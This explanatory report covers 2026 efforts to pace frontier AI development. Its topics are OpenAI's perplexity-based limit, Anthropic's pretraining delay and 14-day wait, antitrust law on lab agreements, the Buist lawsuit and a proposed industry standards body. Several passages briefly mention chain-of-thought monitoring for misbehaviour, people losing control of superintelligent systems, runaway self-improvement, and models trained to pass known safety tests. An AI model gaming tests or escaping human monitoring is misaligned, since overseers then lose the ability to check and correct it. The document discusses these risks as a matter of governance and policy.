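A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it gave the token that actually came next a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. The loss is 0 if p is 1, and about 0.69 if p is 0.5. The average loss over a test text is the log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to that number. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

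OpenAI published log-perplexity figures for its models on a fixed sample of its internal code. Log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

Pachocki has a theoretical reason to prefer this measure. Predicting a text is mathematically equivalent to compressing it, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. He believes that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to do this, and that other techniques mainly put that intelligence to use. Perplexity is also useful in practice because it can keep falling after models get nearly everything right on ordinary benchmarks and those benchmarks stop being informative.

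New abilities also seemed to arrive at particular levels. Pachocki reports that major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged below 0.8, and that the model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, 2026). OpenAI expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but Pachocki does not know what they will be.

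He wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can monitor their models better. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* quotes him as wanting "an industry standard that specifies a first limit on development". He did not suggest a number or a date for that limit, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

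Pachocki says the figures are hard to compare across labs because developers test on different texts and train on different data. Labs also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score. Suppose two models give a line of code the same overall probability, with a total loss of 8. If one model splits the line into ten tokens and the other into eight, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0.

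Labs could remove this difference by scoring their models per character on the same text. They would still need to agree on the text, and a lab whose training data resembled it would score better even if its model were no more capable. Rivals can't use OpenAI's current test unless OpenAI shares its private code with them.

A bigger problem is that a model can improve a lot with little change in its perplexity. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem step by step before answering, makes the model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved in that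 time.

Even so, Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer also known as thezvi, finds the measure useful and credits OpenAI for publishing the data despite the real disadvantage to itself. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, doubted that perplexity was exactly the right metric for pacing but preferred it to measuring computing power, because developers keep learning to get more from the same amount. A ceiling would probably have to combine perplexity with tests of the finished model. Pachocki's reference to "other measurements" allows for such tests, though more measurements also give the labs more to disagree about.

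### The statements of 30 November

Amodei's second essay and a statement by Altman and Brockman appeared within hours of each other. Amodei announced several things that Anthropic had already done or would do:

- It had put off pretraining its next model, the longest and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security and safety work by then.
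- For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable.
- It had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees.
- It had delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

Amodei said the pretraining delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend. He said no safety incident had prompted the delay. He also reported that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

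The 14-day wait is a small version of a law Amodei wants Congress to pass.

| | Anthropic's own rule | Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must wait | Anthropic | Every frontier developer |
| Length | 14 days | About 60 to 90 days at first |
| Work still allowed on the new model | Safety, alignment and security | Narrow exceptions for safety and compliance |
| Who can change the length | Anthropic | A government agency, which could extend it considerably |

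He compares the wait to control rods in a nuclear reactor. If each new model immediately starts work on the next, the cycle could speed up until people can't follow it, and a compulsory gap limits its speed.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* is more general. Altman and Brockman want to limit how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. They argue that people could lose control even of a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand it. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first, the main question would be whether people can monitor what the model is doing.

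Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" on the day he published it. Its only firm commitment is that OpenAI will keep publishing its perplexity results. The company also said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that took away people's control over the future, but OpenAI itself would judge whether that condition had been met.

### Parallel acts or a joint agreement?

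In a joint agreement, each firm accepts a limit in exchange for the others doing the same. None of the 2026 pauses has been shown to be part of such an agreement. Amodei calls Anthropic's steps "voluntary and unilateral", and OpenAI announced its pauses alone. Exame notes that Pachocki's proposal did not announce an agreement between companies, and The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer accepting it.

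The promises to admit evaluators came closest to an exchange, because Altman explicitly matched what Amodei had offered. But neither man made his promise conditional on the other's, so if one company stopped admitting evaluators, the other would have no claim against it. The timing of the November statements is weak evidence of coordination, since OpenAI may just have wanted to respond while people were paying attention.

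Altman says the labs agreed under the White House accord to establish standards and best practices, and several are planning a joint standards body. Neither of these limits how fast they develop AI. Plaintiffs have alleged in court that the labs did agree to slow down, but the allegation alone doesn't show that they did.

Firms can sometimes restrain one another without an agreement, as in the repeated game described earlier, but only if each notices when the other cheats. The labs are badly placed to notice. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and Altman complained at a November conference of a race "in the fog of war", TheWrap reports. If Anthropic secretly broke its 14-day rule, OpenAI might suspect nothing until a better model appeared months later.

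METR could reduce this problem because it works with both companies. If it had the same access to each and could publish what it found, each lab would learn whether the other was keeping its commitments without seeing the other's secrets. Published accounts of METR's work contain no mention of either lab giving it this role.

Amodei also hopes that good practices will spread by example, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates cite safety because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also objects that by staying near the front, Anthropic encourages rivals to race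 towards superintelligence.

Labs are more likely to copy a rival's use of embedded evaluators than its pause. Embedded evaluators give a lab a selling point with recruits at moderate cost. When a rival pauses, a lab that keeps working can use those weeks to catch up.

### Are the pauses credible?

The best argument for believing the companies is that pausing is a sacrifice. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley adds that moving researchers from capabilities to safety is also a sacrifice. A company that only wanted good publicity could have left them working on capabilities.

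Outsiders can also see some of what a lab gives up by slowing down. Customers notice when a promised model has not arrived, and OpenAI's cancelled release was news around the world. Pachocki's perplexity figures gave rivals a clearer view of OpenAI's progress than a company would normally offer.

The start of pretraining is much harder to see. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. The blog adds that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus of 26 October. This partly supports Anthropic's account, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and the blog's writer accepts that the company did move something. But it also means the November announcement was not entirely new.

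Anthropic's products meanwhile arrived on schedule. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The later pause in general releases may reduce its sales, but the pretraining delay won't affect customers until the date the next model would otherwise have come out. Amodei acknowledges in his notes that smaller research continued during the delay and will make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all of it.

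Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the 14-day wait is far too short. He compares this to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits under the proposed law would total about 12 to 18 months.

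Even these totals are upper limits. Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so the company loses only the extra help the new one would have given. Anthropic also decides which projects count as safety research and which as capabilities research, and the line between them is often unclear. For example, work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to customers.

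Häggström and Amodei disagree mostly about how much slowing is enough. Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. He believes that careful developers can make the risks very small, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Someone who accepts this may reasonably see 14 days as a useful trial of a rule that can be expanded. Someone who doubts that anyone knows how to control a much smarter system would expect a short wait only to delay an accident.

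Neither side can identify a penalty for backing out. If Anthropic ended its delay early or dropped the 14-day rule, it would get bad publicity and some staff might resign. It already revised its safety policy in February to remove an earlier promise to pause.

### Amodei's case for a law

Amodei thinks only a law can make companies comply across the industry, according to UA.News. The waiting period is one of five principles he suggests for such a law. Developers would also have to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, submit to tests by the government or licensed auditors, and accept embedded evaluators. A regulator could ban the release of a model that is too dangerous.

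The fifth principle is to slow frontier AI development directly. Congress could limit the computing power that companies use to raise capabilities, or forbid them to train or deploy models above a certain level without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the second approach, with an agency to set the levels. This resembles OpenAI's idea of thresholds, except that someone other than the developers would enforce them.

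Critics reply that a market leader can use regulation to burden smaller competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. Some of Amodei's requests don't fit the accusation well. He wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could impose stricter rules. He also wants companies that comply with the law to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

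Anthropic's lobbying has been less clear on the first point. In October someone leaked a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. Semafor reported, according to UA.News, that one of Anthropic's top lobbyists then promised to revise the draft, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

In its November statement, OpenAI did not explain what role the government should have or what would happen to a company that crossed a limit. Altman had welcomed a federal framework in September, so he may have left the question for later. But the two companies have partly switched positions since June, when OpenAI insisted on leaving the decision to governments.

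## Does competition law allow safety agreements?

In the United States, rival AI developers can legally warn one another about dangerous flaws and study safety together. But an agreement to delay training for six months would probably be illegal, however good the reasons for it. In September 2026, four paying users of AI products sued the leading developers, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down.

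### What Section 1 prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody, since a baker who promises to buy flour only from one mill can't buy it from another. The Supreme Court therefore applies the section only to unreasonable restraints, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in an analysis of pacing agreements.

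Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement between at least two independent parties. A developer that decides on its own to delay a model has not made an agreement, even if its rivals notice and do the same. But an agreement does not have to be written or spoken. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients and asked them to make competing cinemas charge more for tickets. The distributors largely did so, each knowing that the others had received the same request, and the Supreme Court held that this was enough to infer a conspiracy.

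A chief executive's public call for the whole industry to slow down partly resembles that letter. Still, a plaintiff must show more than similar behavior, because firms in the same position often make the same choice independently. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, or the judge will dismiss it before the plaintiff can demand internal documents.

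Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers, rig bids or restrict output are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without asking what effect they had. The Justice Department can also prosecute them as crimes. Most other agreements fall under the *rule of reason*, which has three steps. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harmed competition, for instance by raising prices or lowering quality. The defendants may then show that it also helped competition, perhaps by creating a product none of them could have made alone. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have produced the same benefit.

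A restriction can escape outright condemnation if it is *ancillary*, meaning that it is part of a lawful collaboration and reasonably necessary for it. Two labs that build a testing centre together may agree not to train their products on each other's confidential results, since otherwise neither would share them. Lawyers call a restriction without such a collaboration *naked*. *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry*, published on Mondaq, a site for law firms' articles, argues that competitors may sometimes even agree on prices as part of a genuine joint venture.

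Courts rarely excuse an agreement that does nothing but restrict competition, even if its motives are good. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, on the grounds that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that defendants can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. In 1990 it ruled against court-appointed defence lawyers in Washington, DC, who had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees, even though better-paid lawyers might have served their clients better. Safety can count in a defendant's favour when an agreement improves what customers are buying, as a standard for a safer electrical plug does, but not as a reason to protect customers from competition.

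### Three invented agreements

Suppose three labs that sell most of the world's frontier models agree to tell one another about any jailbreak within 48 hours of finding it. Each lab still decides alone what to build, when to launch it and what to charge, and customers get safer products. A court would apply the rule of reason, and a plaintiff would struggle to show any harm to competition. The risk is that a lab will also disclose a launch date or price to its rivals, for example by mentioning that the jailbreak affects a model it will launch on 3 March for $15 a month.

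Next, the labs agree that none of them will release a model until it has passed the same test of whether it helps with biological weapons. This restricts what each may sell, so the legal risk is higher. They have a reasonable defence, because a common test lets buyers compare models and saves each lab the cost of designing its own. But they could choose a test that a smaller rival can't afford to run. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a newsletter article, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether a competitor's model reaches the market.

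The Supreme Court dealt with a similar abuse in *Allied Tube* (1988). Makers of steel electrical conduit had packed the annual meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. The Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying. The labs would be legally safer if an independent body wrote the test after hearing from small developers, and if each lab published its score and then decided alone whether to release. But this arrangement also binds the labs least, because one with a terrible score could still sell its model.

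Finally, suppose the labs agree not to start training any new model for six months. This agreement involves no joint product, and its direct effect is that models improve more slowly. Holland & Knight write that a court could see it as a restriction of output, and that a collective promise to slow down looks very different from joint safety research in which each lab sets its own timetable.

The labs might argue that the delay is ancillary to such research, because they need the time to finish it. A judge would ask why each lab could not wait on its own. A lab that did so would lose customers to the other two, and competition law exists to preserve that pressure. Cartel members also face a prisoner's dilemma, because each would gain by undercutting the others. Section 1 is meant to stop them from agreeing their way out of it, which is what a pacing agreement would require the labs to do.

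The labs' best argument would be that courts reserve outright condemnation for kinds of restraint they know well, and no court has much experience with agreements about training AI models. A judge might therefore apply the rule of reason. The labs would then have to explain how the agreement benefits customers, and the decision against the engineers rules out the most natural explanation, that racing is too dangerous.

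Losing a private lawsuit would be expensive because plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If ten million subscribers each lost $2 of value a month during a six-month delay, their losses would total $120 million, and the labs would owe $360 million.

### The European car makers

The European Union's equivalent of Section 1 is Article 101 of its main treaty, which expressly covers agreements that limit technical development. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen's group about €502 million and BMW about €373 million for such an agreement. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel to the Commission. All three companies admitted taking part.

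The case concerned AdBlue, a fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. Cars with larger tanks can use more of it between refills and so clean their exhaust better. At technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, the manufacturers agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. The Commission found that these agreements assured each manufacturer that the others would not clean exhaust much better than the law required, although they had the technology to do it. The Commission had never before treated an agreement on technical development as a cartel.

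An AI pacing agreement would be meant to protect people, whereas the car makers held back a technology that protected them. But it would fall into the same legal category, so the labs would need to show that it met the treaty's conditions for an exception. These include that the agreement contributes to production, distribution, or technical or economic progress, and that it doesn't eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products. Both conditions are awkward for an agreement among all the leading firms to slow progress temporarily.

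The case is also a warning about common safety tests. If three labs agree on a minimum and also let one another know that none will exceed it, the minimum becomes a ceiling. But the Commission accepted some of the car makers' cooperation, telling them they could standardise the filler neck of the AdBlue tank, discuss quality standards for the fluid and jointly develop software to control the dose.

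Companies fined by the European Commission can also face damages claims larger than the fine. In July 2020 the Commission fined several buyers of ethylene, a chemical used in plastics, a total of €260 million for coordinating how they negotiated prices. By mid-2026 the sellers were claiming more than €10 billion in damages, nearly 40 times the fine, according to Mondaq.

### Buist v. Anthropic

The American lawsuit began on 18 September 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, six days after Amodei published his call for a slower pace. TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026) describes the plaintiffs as four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini who want to represent all other paid subscribers in the country.

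CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports the plaintiffs' claim that the companies coordinated largely on 12 September, the day Amodei's essay appeared and Altman, Musk and Hassabis confirmed their agreement with him. The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to what the Supreme Court told the engineers. The harm they claim is that a slowdown would make a paid subscription worth less, because the models behind it would improve more slowly.

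Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* adds that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to July. They say it followed a statement in which the leading labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If that statement was *Pacing the Frontier*, the staff letter, it is weak evidence of an agreement between the employers.

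The plaintiffs will find an agreement harder to prove than their confident language suggests. Altman and Musk praised a proposal, which is not the same as promising to follow it. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, so he apparently thought they had not happened yet. The private talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave three of the four defendants an opportunity to make an agreement, but the talks reportedly were not about a slowdown, and known reports do not name SpaceXAI as a participant.

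The plaintiffs also have to prove a loss. When they sued, the alleged agreement was at most a few months old, and four days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI later cancelled a release and Anthropic postponed a training run, which the plaintiffs may cite as the slowdown they predicted. Both companies can answer that they had their own safety and security reasons. Even if the plaintiffs rebutted this, an expert would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement and what subscribers would have paid for the difference. The plaintiffs could seek an injunction without proving past losses, but they would still need to show a real threat of harm.

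The plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow for the sake of safety, Tom's Hardware reports, but they call Amodei's plan a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own accountability with collective restraint. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, told reporters that AI could kill everyone if self-serving private agreements controlled its safety. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Courts generally protect joint lobbying from antitrust claims.

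The public part of the case has so far been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and to invoke arbitration, which would move its dispute from the court to a private decision-maker. Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, reported that the plaintiffs opposed both moves on 27 October. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, published on 16 November, reported that the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself. That decision does not bear on whether the companies agreed to slow down. By early December there was no known ruling on whether the complaint was strong enough to proceed.

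If the lawsuit proceeds, the plaintiffs, who accuse the labs of cooperating too much, can demand messages, agendas and notes from the labs' private meetings. The judge may keep much of this confidential, but the suit could still give outsiders better evidence about those meetings than any of the labs' voluntary commitments has.

### Is Project Glasswing exclusionary?

Critics have also attacked Project Glasswing, Anthropic's consortium for early access to its Mythos models. *The "Safety" Cartel* describes an April 2026 article in ProMarket, a competition policy publication, which argued that the arrangement could break Section 1 because members share sensitive technical information and get a model that other companies can't have. The article added that AI firms have a record of exaggerating security risks to justify restricting access.

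A company may normally choose its own customers, so Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from most of the market is not in itself an agreement. A stronger antitrust case would need evidence that the members decided together whom to exclude, or that they used the meetings to discuss prices or product plans. No such evidence is public. The security reason for withholding Mythos also looks stronger than critics allow, because the model can write working attacks. That reason would look weaker if Anthropic continued to exclude a member's competitor after models with the same abilities were on general sale.

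### The quarrel over an exemption

The labs have asked for different things. CBS News reports that Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" and said officials would not need to take part. Altman said OpenAI could begin work without any exemption. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations would let competitors discuss a delay but not agree to one, so it would remove much less legal risk than the broad exemption.

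Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubts the sincerity of the AI companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", he said on 15 September, meaning that the leading labs wanted protection from new competitors. David Sacks made a similar accusation against Anthropic in 2025, though it concerned regulation. The *Washington Monthly* also called the request for an exemption "a ruse" in October, in its introduction to an article by Hanley and Rao (2026), *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

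Other current and former officials, whose views are collected in an article on Mondaq, think the labs already have what they are asking for. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, said existing laws already deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in the same period, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department official then in charge of the division, also thought the existing framework was sufficient, and said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

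These officials are right about warnings and joint research, but the most controversial request is for permission to slow down together. Kanter also said AI firms "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products. That is true when a company can fix a defect at its own expense, but doubtful when safety requires a delay long enough for customers to leave. Khan's answer has a similar gap. Lawsuits and fines can compensate people for a faulty product, but they would come too late after the kind of catastrophe Amodei fears.

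Ferguson's suspicion applies most strongly to a broad exemption that the largest labs could use as they liked, and would apply less to one that let small developers take part and required officials to approve each agreement.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of a panel of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), without saying who held which view. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One said that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a standard-setting organisation could work under current law, and at least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination.

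One contributor doubted that the agencies are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition. The Supreme Court's decision in the engineers' case arguably forbids it, and if safety could excuse a restraint on competition, other social aims might too. The contributor still preferred guidance to a statute because agencies can change guidance more easily. But if the contributor is right about the law, guidance can't make a joint slowdown legal, because an agency can't overrule the Supreme Court.

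### Four routes to certainty

| Route | What the labs would get | Protection from private lawsuits | Would it cover a joint six-month delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy statement like that of 2014 | The agencies' general view of a type of cooperation | None directly, though a judge may find it persuasive | No, if it followed the 2014 model |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's intentions on one specific plan | None directly, though a judge may find it persuasive | Only if the department approved of the delay, which is unlikely |
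| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason, with single instead of triple damages | Partial | Almost certainly not |
| New statutory safe harbour | Whatever Congress decides | Complete, if Congress says so | Yes, if Congress says so |

In their 2014 statement, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They meant technical details, such as malware signatures, which reveal little about a company's prices or plans. A warning about a jailbreak fits this description well. As the article on Mondaq notes, the statement doesn't settle what companies may say to one another about capabilities, release dates or the pace of development.

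A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review of a plan before carrying it out, and the department says whether it currently intends to sue. In 2000, the department used this procedure to clear a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for power companies, to exchange cybersecurity information. The department normally publishes both the request and its reply, so a lab that applied would normally have to disclose what it planned to do with its rivals. No public rule requires the Frontier Model Forum's members to disclose this.

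The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research, joint production and some organisations that write standards. Courts must judge such ventures under the rule of reason. If the members notify the government within 90 days of signing, private plaintiffs can generally recover only their actual losses. The labs could use the act to build safety tests together. But Congress excluded most agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, such as a promise by each lab to stop training its own models. Holland & Knight also describe the act's protection as only partial.

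Only a new law could reliably protect a pacing agreement. Congress has passed a temporary exemption before, in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, for companies that exchange cyber threat indicators. An exemption for pacing would be much more controversial, because companies would be agreeing to withhold better products. Congress could instead order the delay itself, as Amodei later proposed with his compulsory waiting period, so that companies would not need an agreement.

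General guidance is also missing. In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which dated from 2000. Ferguson complained that this "left millions of businesses in the dark". *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that the agencies opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026 and took comments until May. They were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and no replacement was known by early December. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that President Trump nominated Adam Candeub on 21 July to lead the Antitrust Division, so the division may have a new head when the replacement is finished.

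Losing the old guidelines matters less to the largest labs than their complaints might suggest. Under the guidelines' safe zones, the agencies would normally leave a collaboration alone if its members held no more than 20% of the market, or if at least three other independent research efforts competed with it. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, has proposed a 25% threshold for research collaborations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together would almost certainly exceed both the 20% and 25% thresholds. The safe zones also did not cover agreements that are illegal outright.

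### Obstacle or excuse?

The labs have good reason to say that they can't promise one another to slow down without the government's help. Competition law is an obstacle to a shared delay or a common ceiling on computing power. It would also be an obstacle to the industry-wide limit based on perplexity that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed, if the labs adopted it by agreement. The Buist suit shows that plaintiffs may sue before they have proof of an agreement.

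Competition law also makes it harder for a coalition to punish its members, because the penalties most likely to deter a rich company are among the legally riskiest for its rivals to impose. A coalition can usually expel a member that breaks its rules, but expulsion does little to deter a company that can still buy chips and sell models. If several labs and cloud companies instead agreed not to rent computers to any developer that released an untested model, that would be a group boycott. The Supreme Court ruled against a group boycott in 1941, when dress designers refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs.

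Fear of antitrust liability is a poor excuse for not taking steps a lab can take alone. Any lab can publish its test results or delay a dangerous model without consulting a competitor, and Holland & Knight note that the same is true of admitting embedded evaluators. The Forum's members could publish the text of their information-sharing agreement, since antitrust law does not require them to keep it secret. They could also warn a small developer about a jailbreak that affects its model.

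Common tests and joint standards lie in between, and a lab's sincerity is easier to judge in those cases. A lab that fears a lawsuit over a specific plan can submit it to the Justice Department for a business review, and Woodward has promised a meeting. No lab is publicly known to have requested a review of joint AI safety work. One may have done so privately, because the department usually publishes a request only when it replies.

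## Can the labs create their own regulator?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry runs or funds to set rules for its own members. They provisionally call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Most public information about the plan comes from one news report with anonymous sources.

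### Hassabis's proposal

The idea gained wide support after 14 July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It called for a US standards body for the most capable models, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would provide most of the money so that the body could hire leading researchers and run large tests. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

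The scheme would work in four steps:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on them. A model that meets the threshold is "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether it is open or closed.
2. The developer voluntarily shares the model for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and the national laboratories help where national security is involved.
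4. Once the tests have proved reliable, developers must pass them before they can deploy a frontier model in the United States.

Hassabis expected the body to update its tests about once a quarter at first. It would eventually write tests that the labs had never seen, so that they could not train their models to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, it could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs. But until the fourth step, a developer that expected a bad result could withhold its model from testing.

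Hassabis wanted the body operating before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported a week later that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among those who endorsed the plan. Amodei wanted a stronger regulator, a federal agency with the power from its first day to block a model's release, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares to the Federal Aviation Administration.

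### From the essay to a working group

On 13 September, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been discussing such a body before Amodei called for a slower pace. OpenAI confirmed the work two days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The talks were several weeks old by then, so they probably began in late July or August, soon after Hassabis's essay.

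The Information then reported SAFA's name on 24 September and said that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* names Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the Trump administration, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, as possible chief executives. The working group's shortlist for chair included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg. The group had not formally approached everyone on its list, according to a Chinese-language account by Li Jia, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

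By early December there was still no public sign of a launch, a charter, a list of members or a chief executive. On 2 December, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) listed a FINRA for AI among ideas that policymakers and commentators had "floated". The founders may be working quietly, but they also have other forums for writing standards. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September agreed to meet regularly for that purpose, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic also joined six governments in a pledge to develop and follow common technical standards. Google did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, so SAFA's founders do not always act together.

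### Why the government-backed version stalled

The three companies originally wanted federal oversight, and for a while they seemed likely to get it. Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes the proposed body as an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input.

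Officials drafted an executive order. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. Li adds that it stalled because Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, opposed it in public. These explanations are compatible, since officials may have listened to two of the country's most powerful executives. But both rely on anonymous sources, and anyone close to the three labs would have had a motive to blame companies outside the group.

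Zuckerberg and Huang had both questioned the need for more AI regulation. Their companies also have specific reasons to distrust a shared regulator. Meta competes with all three founders' labs. Under Hassabis's plan, labs like these would advise on the first tests and help fund an organisation that could examine Meta's unreleased models for weeks. Even with strict confidentiality rules, Meta would have to trust a body partly funded by its rivals.

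Hassabis expects labs to work with the body on serious flaws that appear after release, but the developer of an open model can't repair copies that other people have already downloaded. A reviewer might therefore reject an open model that would have been acceptable as a paid service, where the developer can add safeguards later. This may be right for safety, but it would favour companies that sell access to closed models, as the three founders mainly do.

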